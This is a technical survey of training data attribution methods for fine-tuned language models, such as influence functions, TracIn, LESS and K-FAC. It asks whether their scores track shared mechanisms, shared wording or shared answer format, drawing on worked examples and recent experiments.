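# Tracing Fine-Tuning's Effect on Language Model Predictions: Shared Mechanisms or Shared Wording in the Training Data

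## Fine-tuning and the methods that trace answers to training examples

Developers fine-tune a language model by starting with a base model, which has learned general language from a very large body of text, and training it further on a smaller set of examples chosen for some purpose, such as answering medical questions or following instructions. The fine-tuned model answers some questions differently from the base model. Researchers use training data attribution to try to trace such answers back to the data. An attribution method scores every training example by how much it contributed to one particular output, called the query.

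Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, built a case in which they knew the true causes in advance. They invented functions that return the same value for every input number and gave them names that were new to their model, the four-billion-parameter Qwen3.5-4B. They then fine-tuned the model on documents explaining the functions. If f is one of these functions, the model can correctly complete "The output of f(67) is" before fine-tuning only by a lucky guess. The change from a wrong answer to a correct one after fine-tuning is called a positive flip. Looking only at positive flips has its own pitfalls.

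Only the documents that explain f can be responsible for the model's answer, because the fact appears nowhere else. In some runs, half of the fine-tuning set consisted of distractors, documents that copy the question's phrasing but describe an irrelevant function. The documents that explain f never use that phrasing, so a method that favors shared phrasing will select the distractors.

The method returns a ranked list of training examples, but outside constructed tests no one knows the correct explanation in advance, so someone has to work out why the top examples ranked highly. They may depend on the same rule or procedure as the query (a mechanism match), share only its words (a wording match), call for the same kind of answer (a format match), or strengthen a general tendency that helps with many questions. Telling these apart requires knowing what the scores measure.

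### Loss, gradients and low-rank adapters

A language model contains a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Given a stretch of text, it computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The loss measures how far off that prediction was, and equals minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave the correct token. If the model gives the right value of f a probability of 1%, the loss is about 4.6; at 90% it is about 0.1. For an answer of several tokens, the loss is usually the average over those tokens.

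The gradient is a list of slopes, one per parameter: how steeply the loss would rise if that parameter went up a little. In stochastic gradient descent, the simplest training procedure, each step moves every parameter a short distance against its slope:

$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\eta\,\nabla L(z,\theta_t)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the parameters, $z$ for the training example, $\nabla L$ for the gradient of the loss and $\eta$ for the step size. The step lowers the loss on $z$. It also changes the loss on other texts, because the model processes them with the same parameters, and most attribution scores are meant to estimate this side effect. In practice, language-model training mostly uses Adam, a refinement that smooths the gradient over recent steps and divides each parameter's step by the usual size of its gradients.

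Full fine-tuning updates every parameter, which for a model like GPT-3 means 175 billion of them. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed a cheaper way that has since become very common. A model's parameters sit mostly in large matrices. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes each original matrix $W_0$ and learns a correction to it, so that the model computes with

$$W_0 + BA$$

where $B$ is tall and thin and $A$ is short and wide. A matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 has about 16.8 million entries; with an inner dimension of 8, $B$ and $A$ together have 65,536. $B$ starts at zero, so training begins exactly at the base model. On GPT-3 the technique cut the number of trainable parameters by a factor of up to 10,000, and the file that stores one fine-tuned version shrank from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. For attribution LoRA has a convenient side: everything fine-tuning did to the model is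 in the adapters, and gradients need to cover only those.

### The ideal: train again without the example

The natural way to define an example's contribution is to take it away. Fine-tune the base model on the whole set and record the loss on the query $z'$. Then go back to the base model, fine-tune on everything except $z$, and record the loss again. The leave-one-out effect is the difference:

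$$\text{LOO}(z,z') = L(z',\theta^*_{-z}) - L(z',\theta^*)$$

with $\theta^*$ for the parameters after training on the full set and $\theta^*_{-z}$ for those after training without $z$. A positive value means that the query's loss goes up when $z$ is missing, so $z$ supported the answer.

Each such number requires a training run. Instruction-tuning collections are large. The one that Xia, Malladi and colleagues (2024) searched for useful data in *LESS* holds about 270,000 examples. Scoring all of them this way would take about 270,000 fine-tuning runs, and more to average out the randomness of training. Researchers therefore compute the quantity directly only for small models or a few chosen examples, and use it as a standard for judging estimates that need less computation.

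### The influence function

Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, brought an estimate of the leave-one-out effect from robust statistics into deep learning. Instead of deleting $z$, imagine giving it slightly more weight, $\epsilon$, in the training loss. At a minimum of the training loss the gradients of all $n$ examples balance out to zero. The extra weight upsets the balance, and the parameters shift until it returns:

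$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\nabla L(z_i,\theta_\epsilon)+\epsilon\,\nabla L(z,\theta_\epsilon)=0$$

Differentiating this condition at $\epsilon=0$ gives the speed at which the parameters move, $-H^{-1}\nabla L(z,\theta^*)$, where $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. Removing $z$ altogether corresponds to $\epsilon=-1/n$. Multiplying the resulting shift by the query's gradient turns a change in parameters into a change in the query's loss. Without the constant $1/n$, the score is

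$$I(z,z')=\nabla L(z',\theta^*)^{\top}\,H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z,\theta^*)$$

*Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) uses this form. Koh and Liang's version has a minus sign because it measures how giving a training example more weight changes the loss. With the sign used here, a positive score means the training example helps. *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020) interprets such a score to mean that removing the example should lower the model's confidence in its prediction.

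The query gradient, on the left, shows which parameters affect this answer. A training example that changes only other parameters gets a score of zero.

The training gradient, on the right, gives the direction and size of $z$'s effect on the parameters. Examples that the model still predicts badly have large gradients and can dominate the scores, as Koh and Liang point out. Examples that it predicts well have small gradients, which is a problem for tracing facts. Yu and colleagues note that the gradient of the usual loss contains a factor $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability of the correct token. Once a fine-tuned model predicts the value of f with near certainty, the token that taught it the value contributes almost nothing to the score. In one run with distractors, plain gradient products recovered 1% of the responsible documents. Using a loss without that factor and counting only the ten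 highest-scoring tokens in each document raised this to 100%. The gradients had contained the information needed to identify these documents, but the standard method lost it by averaging.

The inverse Hessian in the middle accounts for curvature, which is how quickly the training loss gets worse as the parameters leave the minimum in a given direction. Where curvature is high, moving the parameters sharply raises the loss on the other training examples, so $z$ changes the model little. Suppose a model has just two parameters, with curvature 10 along the first and 0.5 along the second, and the query gradient is (1, 1). Training example A has gradient (3, 0) and example B has (0, 1). Multiplying the gradients directly gives A a score of 3 and B a score of 1. Including the inverse Hessian divides each component by its curvature, so A drops to 3/10 = 0.3 and B rises to 1/0.5 = 2. The ranking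 reverses because the rest of the data constrains the first parameter much more tightly than the second.

Koh and Liang checked the formula against retraining on images of handwritten digits. With logistic regression, a simple model whose loss has a single minimum, the predicted and actual changes matched closely for the 500 most influential training images. The first problem with larger models is the size of the Hessian, whose number of entries is the square of the number of parameters. Even an adapter with ten million parameters would need a matrix of a hundred trillion entries, which would then have to be inverted. Practical methods differ mainly in what they use instead.

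### Approximations that use gradients

*Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Pruthi, Liu and colleagues, 2020) introduces TracIn, which avoids the Hessian by following the actual training run. The influence of a training example $z$ is the net reduction in the query's loss over all the steps that use $z$. If every step uses one example, the influences of all examples add up exactly to the total fall in the query's loss over training. For fine-tuning, this total is the base model's loss on the query minus the fine-tuned model's loss.

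Measuring the query's loss at every step would mean choosing the query before training, so Pruthi and colleagues approximate. For small steps the reduction is close to the step size times the dot product of the two gradients. They then evaluate this only at $k$ saved snapshots of the model, called checkpoints:

$$\text{TracIn}(z,z')=\sum_{i=1}^{k}\eta_i\,\nabla L(z,\theta_i)\cdot\nabla L(z',\theta_i)$$

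On a small digit classifier, the gradient estimate of a step's effect on loss correlated with the actual change at 0.978. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022), a survey, points out, however, that real training processes examples in batches and rarely uses plain gradient descent. TracIn handles batches by splitting the credit for a step among the batch's examples according to their gradients, but its formula needs adjusting for other optimisers.

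The simplest version, called gradient similarity, uses only the last checkpoint and takes the dot product or cosine of the two gradients. This amounts to setting the Hessian to the identity matrix, which treats curvature as the same in every direction. In the toy case, it gives A a score of 3 and B a score of 1. Gradient similarity is popular because it takes little compute, with one gradient per example and no curvature to fit. It also doesn't need earlier checkpoints, which outsiders who download a finished model usually lack.

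LESS, the method of Xia and colleagues, is a TracIn variant for choosing fine-tuning data. It replaces the raw training gradient with the update that Adam would make, and the dot product with the cosine, which compares only the directions of the two gradient vectors and ignores their lengths. LESS uses the cosine because dot products favour short training examples, whatever they contain. An answer's gradient is the mean of its tokens' gradients, and this mean tends to be smaller for longer answers. Under the cosine, A and B in the toy case tie at 0.71, because A's advantage came entirely from the length of its gradient.

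To reduce computation, LESS first trains a LoRA adapter for four passes through a random 5% of the data and saves a checkpoint after each pass. For the seven-billion-parameter Llama 2, the adapter's gradient has less than 2% as many entries as the model has parameters. LESS then multiplies the gradient by a random matrix of plus and minus ones, which compresses it to 8,192 numbers while roughly preserving the products between gradients. Finally, it ranks the pool against a handful of examples of the target task and keeps the top 5%. Xia and colleagues interpret the selected examples as requiring the same reasoning skills as the target task, whereas *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods* (Kim, Jung and colleagues, 2026) finds that gradient scores follow the answer format.

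*Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2024) reintroduces some of the curvature. Its method, TrackStar, handled an eight-billion-parameter model and 365 million passages of pretraining text. TrackStar divides each component of the gradient by that component's typical size, which the optimiser has already estimated, and projects the result to 65,536 numbers. It then corrects the result with a matrix $R$, built from products of the gradients, that stands in for the Hessian. Finally, it scales every vector to length one, as the cosine does. If $R$ matched the true curvature in the toy case, A would score 0.22 and B 0.98.

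The way $R$ is estimated affects how much shared wording and format count. When Chang and colleagues estimated it from training gradients alone, the same passages came up for many queries, and these passages largely mimicked the template of the questions. To correct this, they mixed in the gradients of the queries, with a weight of 0.90 or 0.99 depending on the dataset, so that anything common to all the queries, such as a shared phrasing, counts for less. This is a sensible correction, but it doesn't remove the effect of a phrase that only one query shares with a training passage.

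K-FAC (Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) is meant to approximate the Hessian more closely. It starts from a related matrix, the Fisher information, which never has negative curvature, and treats each layer of the network separately. Within a layer, the gradient is the product of the incoming signal and the error signal coming back from the output. K-FAC assumes that these two signals are statistically independent, so the layer's curvature factors into two small matrices, one for each signal. For a 4,096 by 4,096 layer, the full curvature matrix would have about 280 trillion entries, while the two factors have about 34 million between them. Fitting them takes a single pass over the training data.

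EK-FAC adds an eigenvalue correction to K-FAC. It keeps the directions that K-FAC found and re-measures the curvature along each one, which requires another pass. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) used it in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* to compute influences for models of up to 52 billion parameters. The correction may have little effect on rankings. Sindlinger and colleagues found a rank correlation of at least 0.97 between K-FAC and EK-FAC scores on a small set of queries, and used plain K-FAC for their main experiments.

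### Two rivals that ignore training

Keyword search is another way to find documents related to a question. BM25, a standard ranking formula from search engines, scores each document by the query words it contains. It gives more weight to rare words, gives less weight to each repetition of a word, and adjusts for document length. It uses neither gradients nor a language model. BM25 did well in the invented-function test even with distractors present, because each function's name is a rare word that appears in both the question and the right documents. Yu and colleagues consider this a weakness of their benchmark and call for datasets where matching words is not enough to find the right documents.

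Embedding similarity compares texts by their approximate meaning rather than their shared words. A separate model turns each text into a vector, with texts on similar subjects placed close together, and the score is the similarity of two vectors. This method can connect "car" with "automobile", which BM25 cannot. A variant called RepSim takes the vector from the last layer of the model under study, at the last token of the text. RepSim did poorly throughout Yu and colleagues' tests.

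BM25 and external embedding models are useful as controls because neither has access to what fine-tuning did. If an influence method returns the same documents as BM25, its ranking gives no evidence of anything beyond shared wording. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compared twelve methods on seven LoRA-tuned models and five tasks. Methods of the same family, such as two that use gradients, agreed moderately in their scores. Agreement between families was low and depended on the task, though it was stable across models. So gradient scores contain something that word counts miss, but the comparison cannot show whether it is a shared mechanism, a shared answer format or noise.

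### Where the assumptions fail

The derivation of the influence function assumes that the model is at a minimum of the training loss, where the gradients of the training examples sum to zero. Neural network training usually stops before reaching a minimum, and the loss surface may curve downwards in some directions, in which case the inverse Hessian can give a score the wrong sign. The usual remedy, damping, adds a constant to the curvature in every direction. According to Sindlinger and colleagues, earlier work has shown that such remedies move the score away from the leave-one-out effect it was meant to estimate.

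Grosse and colleagues concede that their method approximates only a local quantity, the model's response near its trained parameters. They expect it to miss strongly nonlinear events in training, such as the formation of complex circuits, the internal mechanisms a network uses to carry out a task. If fine-tuning taught the model a new procedure, the method may therefore underestimate the influence of the examples that taught it.

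In *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods*, Wei, Padhi and colleagues (2024) accept that gradient-based methods are local and choose a standard of comparison to suit. They take the finished model, train it a little further with and without an example, and compare the outputs. By this standard, dot products and cosines of gradients are sometimes very accurate at first but get worse as the extra training continues. Influence functions are more stable but never as accurate as the simpler scores at their best, so a more elaborate treatment of curvature doesn't guarantee a better answer on this test.

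Random seeds cause a separate difficulty. The seed sets the order of the training examples, among other things, so two runs on the same data with different seeds produce different models. The effect of one example among thousands can easily be smaller than the difference between those models. A leave-one-out estimate from a single pair of runs may therefore be mostly noise. Wei and colleagues average over repeated runs for this reason, but this multiplies the amount of computation, which was already the obstacle.

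Leave-one-out scores can also miss the effect of examples that work as a group. In the largest version of the invented-function test, 50 documents explain each function. If one is deleted, the other 49 still teach the value, so each document's leave-one-out score may be close to zero even though the 50 together are the whole cause. Pruthi and colleagues make this argument about near copies in favour of TracIn, which credits each document with how much it reduced the loss when the model trained on it. But that credit depends on the order of training, because a document that arrives after the model has learned the fact has little loss left to remove. Neither score measures the effect of deleting all 50 documents, and adding up their individual influence scores does not reliably estimate it. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) notes in its review of recent studies that when researchers filtered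 or reweighted the data of large language models, the results sometimes bore little relation to the influence estimates.

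## What it means for two examples to share a mechanism

Suppose a fine-tuned model answers the following question correctly, and someone wants to know which training examples are responsible:

> A patient on a steady daily dose of warfarin starts a second drug, which blocks the enzyme that clears warfarin. What happens to the warfarin level? (A) It rises. (B) It falls.

The answer is A. The patient takes in as much warfarin (a blood thinner) as before, but the body now removes it more slowly, so it builds up. A training example can resemble this query in wording, answer format, topic, or the mechanism behind the answer. Each example below matches the query in one of these ways and, as far as possible, in no other.

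| Training example | Answer | What it shares with the query |
|---|---|---|
| A patient coach starts a second daily chess class, on steady play that blocks an attack. Which game does the class cover? | Chess | Wording |
| Which city is Peru's capital? (A) Lima. (B) Quito. | A | Answer format |
| From which plant do chemists extract digoxin? | Foxglove | Topic |
| Water runs into a bath at a constant rate. Someone half closes the drain. Describe the bath an hour later. | Fuller, because for a while less water left than arrived. | Mechanism |

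The chess question shares six content words with the query, although "patient" means something else in it. The digoxin question is in the same field as the query, since digoxin is a heart medicine, but it only requires recalling a fact. The bath fills for the same reason that warfarin builds up. Format and wording overlap slightly as categories, because the labels (A) and (B) are themselves text, so examples with the same format nearly always share a little wording.

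### How three methods might rank the four examples

BM25 would put the chess question first by a wide margin. The Peru question might score a little for its option letters. The other two share only words like "a" and "the" with the query and would score close to zero.

An embedding model would probably rank the digoxin example first, since both texts concern medicines. The chess question could still rank above the bath example, because embeddings reflect shared words as well as meaning.

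The gradient score takes more working out. Since a layer's gradient is its incoming signal times the returning error signal, the dot product of two gradients splits into two factors for the model's last layer and a one-token answer:

$$(e\cdot e')\,(h\cdot h')$$

Here $h$ and $h'$ are the model's internal states just before it answers the query and the training example. The errors $e$ and $e'$ are its predicted probabilities, minus 1 at the correct token. Suppose the base model starts its answer to either multiple-choice question with "The" 80% of the time, and with A or B 10% of the time each. In the order A, B, "The", the error on the query is (−0.9, 0.1, 0.8). The error on the Peru question is the same, so the first factor is 1.46. If Peru's correct option were B, the factor would still be 0.46, because both examples train the model to stop writing "The". The model predicts quite different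 words for the digoxin question, so that factor is close to zero. The Peru question therefore has a good chance of ranking first, even though it isn't about drugs.

The values change once the model has learned to answer with a letter. If it then splits its probability evenly between A and B, an example with the answer A gets 0.5 and one with the answer B gets −0.5.

The bath example gains nothing at the last layer because its answer begins with a different word. The same product applies in each earlier layer, using that layer's own inputs and errors. A shared mechanism can raise the score there if the model handles baths and drugs through similar internal steps. The bath example's longer answer also puts it at a disadvantage in a plain dot product.

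These rankings are illustrations, but they resemble what Schoenegger and Roth saw when they read the nearest neighbours that different methods returned. BM25 often matched prompt templates that recurred across the dataset. Gradient and embedding neighbours often shared the structure or style of their completions but few keywords. Some neighbourhoods combined safety refusals with questions about the model's knowledge cutoff, which have no topic in common but may both call for stock replies.

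A wording match can reflect real influence rather than an error of the method. Anders, Da Silva Gameiro and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Agreement Between Data-Influence and Data-Similarity to Understand LLM Behavior*, ranked 100,000 documents for each of 100 prompts with BM25 and with influence scores. For the one-billion-parameter OLMo2, the two top-100 lists shared 1% of their documents when the influence score used gradients alone, and 11% when it included the Hessian. Unrelated rankings would share about 0.1%. If the Hessian makes the influence estimate more accurate, as is usually assumed, then some of the agreement with BM25 reflects real influence by similarly worded documents.

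### Three senses of "mechanism"

The bath and the warfarin question share a mechanism if "mechanism" means a causal relation in the world. If a drug arrives at a rate $r$ and the body clears a fraction $k$ of it per hour, the level settles at $r/k$, where arrival and clearance balance. Halving $k$ therefore doubles the level. In the bath, water leaves at a rate proportional to the square root of the depth, so halving the drain's opening quadruples the depth at which the bath settles. The two examples match if the label is "slower removal raises the level", but not if it includes the numerical law. Whoever labels the data has to choose the level of detail, and that choice can determine the result.

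In a second sense, a mechanism is a procedure that solves both problems. Adding up a restaurant bill and adding up the populations of three towns take the same procedure, though no causal relation connects them. Two examples can also share a causal relation but need different procedures. A request to translate "With the drain half closed, the bath fills up" into Spanish describes the same causal relation as the warfarin question, but the procedure for answering it is translation.

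In the third sense, two examples share a mechanism if the model uses the same circuit for both. A circuit is a small set of the network's components, with the connections between them, that is enough to produce a particular behaviour. Researchers look for circuits by replacing a component's activity with its activity on a slightly altered input and measuring how the model's answer changes, or by estimating that change from gradients.

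People use one procedure for "44 + 22" and "forty-four plus twenty-two", but language models seem to do so only in part. *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (de Varda, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models, whose median accuracy fell from 87.4% on sums in digits to 36.4% on the same sums in English words. The paper also compared the 1% of units that mattered most for each format and found that about a quarter of the units in each set also belonged to the other. The number of units in both sets divided by the number in either was 0.145, which is low for identical sums but far above the roughly 0.005 that two random sets would give. Models with more overlap did better on the English versions.

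Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026), in *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, reach a conclusion more favourable to a shared mechanism. They found similar circuits for arithmetic in digits and in words, and different circuits when the model had to spell out an expression such as 2 * 1 + 3 instead of calculating it. The two groups may disagree largely because Kisako and colleagues compared connections between large components, whereas de Varda and colleagues compared individual units. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) is consistent with both results. It reports that symbols, code and word problems share a small set of top-ranked neurons, and that neurons further down the ranking are increasingly specific to one format.

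Whether two examples count as sharing a mechanism can depend almost entirely on the unit of comparison. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, extracted circuits for six tasks, including addition and science questions. At the level of whole components, nearly all examples would count as sharing a mechanism, because the circuits of two different tasks had an average overlap of 0.56 with one extraction method, and disabling another task's circuit hurt accuracy almost as much as disabling the task's own. At the level of single neurons, the circuits were specific to their tasks but varied so much between examples that even two addition problems would hardly count. The neurons recurring in at least half of a task's examples made up only about 4% of a typical example's circuit.

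A difference between circuits does not prove a difference in computation. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits for one copying task from five models, varying only how common the copied words were. The circuits looked different, but they worked on one another's inputs, and in all but the smallest model, a core shared by most of them recovered at least 99% of the performance. Repeating the extraction on words of the same frequency also produced different circuits.

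Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, used this kind of transfer test on variants of a single task, such as active and passive versions of the same sentence. In 43 of 136 pairs, each variant's circuit worked on the other variant. In 86 pairs only one of the two circuits transferred, and in 7 neither did. They also showed that a shared circuit can be an artefact. When they pooled arithmetic with a task about which object is in which box, the extraction method returned one circuit that reproduced 92% of the model's behaviour on arithmetic and 70% on the box task. But the circuit extracted from arithmetic alone failed completely on the box task, and most of the pooled circuit consisted of parts from the two tasks' separate circuits.

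A reader can judge the first two senses by reading the two examples. The third requires experiments on the model, and methods that trace training data to internal circuits are meant to test it. Evidence for one sense should not count as evidence for another. For example, a training example about baths may describe the right causal relation and still have no effect on how the model answers questions about drugs.

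### Labels that do not depend on the scores

Any two texts have something in common at some level of abstraction, so finding a similarity between the top-ranked examples and the query doesn't show that they share a mechanism. The chess question and the warfarin question both describe something that blocks a process. The Peru question and the warfarin question both require choosing an option by recalling facts about the world. Someone who already knows that a method ranked these examples highly will easily find such similarities.

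The same problem is clearer when a language model acts as judge. Showing it only top-ranked examples and asking what mechanism they share presupposes that they share one. If no definition is fixed beforehand, the judge can choose a level of abstraction that fits each pair. Without low-ranked examples in the sample, nobody can tell whether the judge would find a shared mechanism in any example it was given. Finding one in 16 of the top 20 examples would not show that the ranking identifies shared mechanisms if the judge also found one in 16 of 20 examples drawn at random.

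Sindlinger and colleagues avoid this by fixing the property before they compute any scores. They choose a property, such as the agreement between "the boy" and "himself", and use an automatic filter to label every training sentence that contains such a construction. They then train one model on all the data and another without the labelled sentences, and keep only the queries that the first gets right and the second gets wrong. Finally, they check whether influence scores find the labelled sentences.

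This careful design is looser in how it handles partial evidence. Many top-ranked sentences lacked the full property but contained part of it, as "The boy hurt his knee" does for "The boy hurt himself". Sindlinger and colleagues defined the categories of partial evidence by looking at retrieved sentences, so the share of such sentences in the top ten is hard to interpret without knowing their share in the whole corpus.

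No automatic filter can recognise "slower removal raises the level" in arbitrary text, so for mechanisms of this kind people have to read the examples. They need a written definition, with borderline cases settled in advance. They should also be blind to the scores, which means that the top-ranked examples arrive shuffled together with low-ranked and random ones. At least two raters should label each pair independently, and the usual measure of their agreement is Cohen's kappa:

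$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is how often they agree and $p_e$ is how often they would agree by chance. The correction matters because mechanism matches are rare in most datasets. Two raters who each answer "no match" 90% of the time will agree on 82% of pairs by chance alone. If they actually agree on 90%, kappa is only 0.44, and the definition probably needs more work. The same procedure suits an LLM judge, whose labels can be compared with those of the human raters.

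Finally, each pair needs a wording score, such as BM25, so that the comparison can hold wording constant. Suppose raters find a mechanism match in 14 of the top 20 examples and in 5 of 20 random ones. If they also find a match in 12 of 20 examples that have the same word overlap as the top 20 but were chosen without regard to attribution score, the attribution scores have added very little to what word counting would have found. Sindlinger and colleagues' BM25 baseline provides a similar case. For sentences with reflexive pronouns, BM25's top ten were all labelled sentences, compared with about 30% for the best influence method, because specific words, such as "himself" and "herself", mark this grammatical property.

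### Crossing mechanism with wording

Statistical adjustment works only if the data contain enough cases where wording and mechanism come apart. In natural datasets they mostly go together. Questions about drug interactions use the vocabulary of drug interactions, and a question about baths uses other words and usually calls for other reasoning too. The remedy is to write the missing cases. For the warfarin query, with the answer format held constant, they could look like this:

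| | Similar words | Different words |
|---|---|---|
| **Same mechanism** | The same question about phenytoin, an epilepsy drug | The bath question, with (A) fuller and (B) emptier |
| **Different mechanism** | The same story about warfarin, followed by "How many drugs does the patient now take? (A) Two. (B) Three." | The question about Peru's capital |

Suppose an attribution method gives the examples in the top row average scores of 0.9 and 0.3, and those in the bottom row 0.7 and 0.1. Changing only the mechanism lowers the score by 0.2 in either column, while changing only the wording lowers it by 0.6 in either row. The scores therefore depend on both, but three times as strongly on wording. A natural dataset would supply mainly the top-left and bottom-right cells, whose scores differ by 0.8, with no way to tell how much of the difference comes from mechanism and how much from wording.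 More data of the same kind would make the estimate of the total difference more precise but wouldn't help separate the two effects. Varying the answer format as well doubles the number of cells, and one experiment has crossed format with task in this way.

The invented-function test of Yu and colleagues contains part of such a design. TRAK, a method that compares compressed gradients with a correction for curvature, found about 90% of the responsible documents when each function had one document, but practically none when the training set included distractors. The crossing was incomplete, however, because the function names still identified the right documents. In a second task, the model learned made-up rules for sorting objects into queues, and the researchers used no distractors. Each rule had its own vocabulary, which made it hard to write a document that shared a query's words but not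 its rule.

Research on analogies offers better material. *When Models Know More Than They Say* (2026) uses stories that follow the same plot, such as temptation, fall and redemption, with different characters, settings and vocabulary. *The Curious Case of Analogies* (2025) pairs each story with a true analogue and a distractor to test whether a model's internal states separate analogy from similar wording. Both papers study how models recognise analogies, so someone would still have to include such stories in a fine-tuning set and attribute the model's answers to training examples.

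The query side needs variation too. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Concept Influence* that attributing from a single test example favours training examples with similar words, because one example cannot show which of its features matter. They replace the query's loss with the strength of a chosen concept inside the model. A simpler precaution is to ask about the same mechanism in several unrelated wordings and see which training examples rank highly for all of them.

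### Shared words inside the model's representations

A small test in *Testing the Validity of Embedding-Based Similarity and Clustering for Handwritten Physics Solutions* (2026) suggests that embeddings could not replace all this labelling, even though they are supposed to measure meaning. The test used short statements about the work done by a Carnot engine, an idealised heat engine. Some expressed the same correct relationship in different ways, and others repeated the same misconception in different ways. The embeddings grouped them largely by phrasing. The paper compares this to physics novices, who are said to sort problems by surface features, while experts sort by principle. It adds that language models can behave more like the experts when they apply grading criteria, which is a reason to give an LLM judge a fixed definition.

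Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, tested the same weakness systematically. Each test used an anchor sentence, a paraphrase with the same meaning, and a distractor that kept most of the anchor's words but changed the meaning. For "A black dog chases a white cat", the paraphrase might be "A white cat flees from a black dog" and the distractor "A white dog chases a black cat". A representation passes if the anchor and the paraphrase are closer to each other than either is to the distractor. The researchers tested every layer of Llama and Gemma models, before and after instruction tuning, and of two embedding models.

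Failures occurred at all depths, though they were less common in the later layers, especially after instruction tuning. The middle layers performed worst, even though a simple classifier had the most trouble recovering the original words from them. So a representation can still be organised by the wording of the text when the words themselves are hard to recover from it.

The specialised embedding models did almost perfectly when the distractor named a different entity, but much worse when only an attribute or a relation had changed, as in the example with the dog and the cat. Mechanisms often differ in this second way. For example, "blocks the enzyme" and "activates the enzyme" differ by one word but have opposite consequences. One of the two models, Qwen3-Embedding-8B, was also in Schoenegger and Roth's comparison of attribution methods. In that comparison, lexical and embedding methods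 were the only methods from different families that predicted each other's pairwise rankings with more than 65% accuracy (chance is 50%).

An embedding score can therefore control for topic and some of the wording, but it cannot be used to label two examples as sharing a mechanism. The same effect can influence gradient scores, because they depend directly on the internal states $h$ and $h'$.

Shared wording may also affect what a model learns from an example. Rizwan and colleagues edited single facts in a model's parameters and then asked it about unrelated facts. Its top answer changed in 56.6% of cases when the question resembled the edited fact in wording, and in 49.3% when it did not. The gap is modest, and editing differs from ordinary fine-tuning, but both change parameters that many answers depend on. If the effects of fine-tuning spread in the same way, training on the chess question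 could change the model's answer about warfarin, and a high ranking for that question would correctly identify a cause.

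## What attribution scores pick out among fine-tuning examples

Xia and colleagues fine-tuned models on the 5% of examples that LESS selected from a pool of 270,000, and these models often did better than models trained on the whole pool. The pool contained no obvious examples of the target tasks, so LESS must have found useful examples of other kinds. After reading the selections, the researchers concluded that gradient similarity goes "beyond surface form cues" and finds examples of the reasoning a task requires. They thought existing methods often pick examples in the same language or on the same topic instead.

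Other work suggests that the scores pick out format instead, and Kim and colleagues list several cases. One group shuffled the labels of a dataset, so that the answers no longer followed from the questions, and found that gradients early in fine-tuning tracked the answer format. Another used gradients to look for harmless training data that resembles harmful data, and retrieved lists, bullet points and maths questions. The best evidence that the scores reflect more than format comes from pretraining documents, where influence seems to become more abstract in larger models. That evidence may not carry over to fine-tuning examples.

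Ordinary benchmarks can't settle the dispute. Tests of factual knowledge, for example, tend to be multiple choice, so attribution scores will pick out the same examples whether they track format or knowledge.

### Crossing the task with the answer format

Kim and colleagues separated the two by putting the questions from five benchmarks into seven formats each. The benchmarks were TriviaQA (general knowledge), SQuAD (finding an answer in a passage), GSM8K (school maths), ARC-Challenge (science) and CRUXEval (predicting the output of a piece of code). Two formats asked for a judgement, either True/False or Yes/No. Four were multiple choice, with options labelled A–D, a–d, W–Z or 1–4. The last asked for the answer in JSON, a notation for structured data. This produced 35 datasets, which included pairs that shared only a task and pairs that shared only a format.

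For 64 examples from each dataset, the researchers computed the gradient of the loss on the answer. They left out the parameters that convert tokens to vectors and back, so that two examples could not get a high score merely because their answers contained the same token. To compare two datasets, they averaged the cosine between gradients over all 4,096 pairs with one example from each.

These raw averages are hard to compare, because single gradients are noisy and some datasets are noisier than others. If the examples in one dataset hardly align with each other, they cannot align much with anything else. The researchers therefore divided by the alignment within each dataset:

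$$\tilde c(A,B)=\frac{\hat c(A,B)}{\sqrt{c_A\,c_B}}$$

Here $\hat c(A,B)$ is the raw average cosine between examples in dataset $A$ and examples in dataset $B$, and $c_A$ and $c_B$ are the average cosines between examples within each dataset. If $c_A = 0.1$, $c_B = 0.4$ and $\hat c(A,B) = 0.08$, the divisor is 0.2 and the corrected alignment is $0.08/0.2 = 0.4$.

That is about what Kim and colleagues found for different benchmarks in the same kind of format. The same benchmark in two kinds of format scored near 0.0. The correction left little noise, as the 280 pairs of datasets that shared neither a task nor a kind of format averaged −0.001, and none exceeded 0.03. Format mattered more than task in eight models from four families, with 1 to 13 billion parameters, and at every stage from early pretraining to the finished chat model.

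The result fits the formula for a gradient score, which multiplies the similarity of two error signals by the similarity of two internal states. If one answer is a letter and the other is a line of JSON, the errors concern different tokens, so their similarity is close to zero and the score is low even when the internal states are similar.

Format in this experiment also differs from wording. Datasets that labeled their options A–D aligned with datasets that labeled them 1–4, even though the labels have no characters in common. The datasets share the layout of a question with four options and the task of picking one.

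The questions also affect the score when the format matches, so the contrast is less one-sided than it looks from the two averages. By the formula, a dataset compared with itself scores exactly 1. Keeping the format but switching to another benchmark lowers the score to about 0.4. The skills the questions require, their topics or their vocabulary could each account for the drop, and the experiment did not vary these separately.

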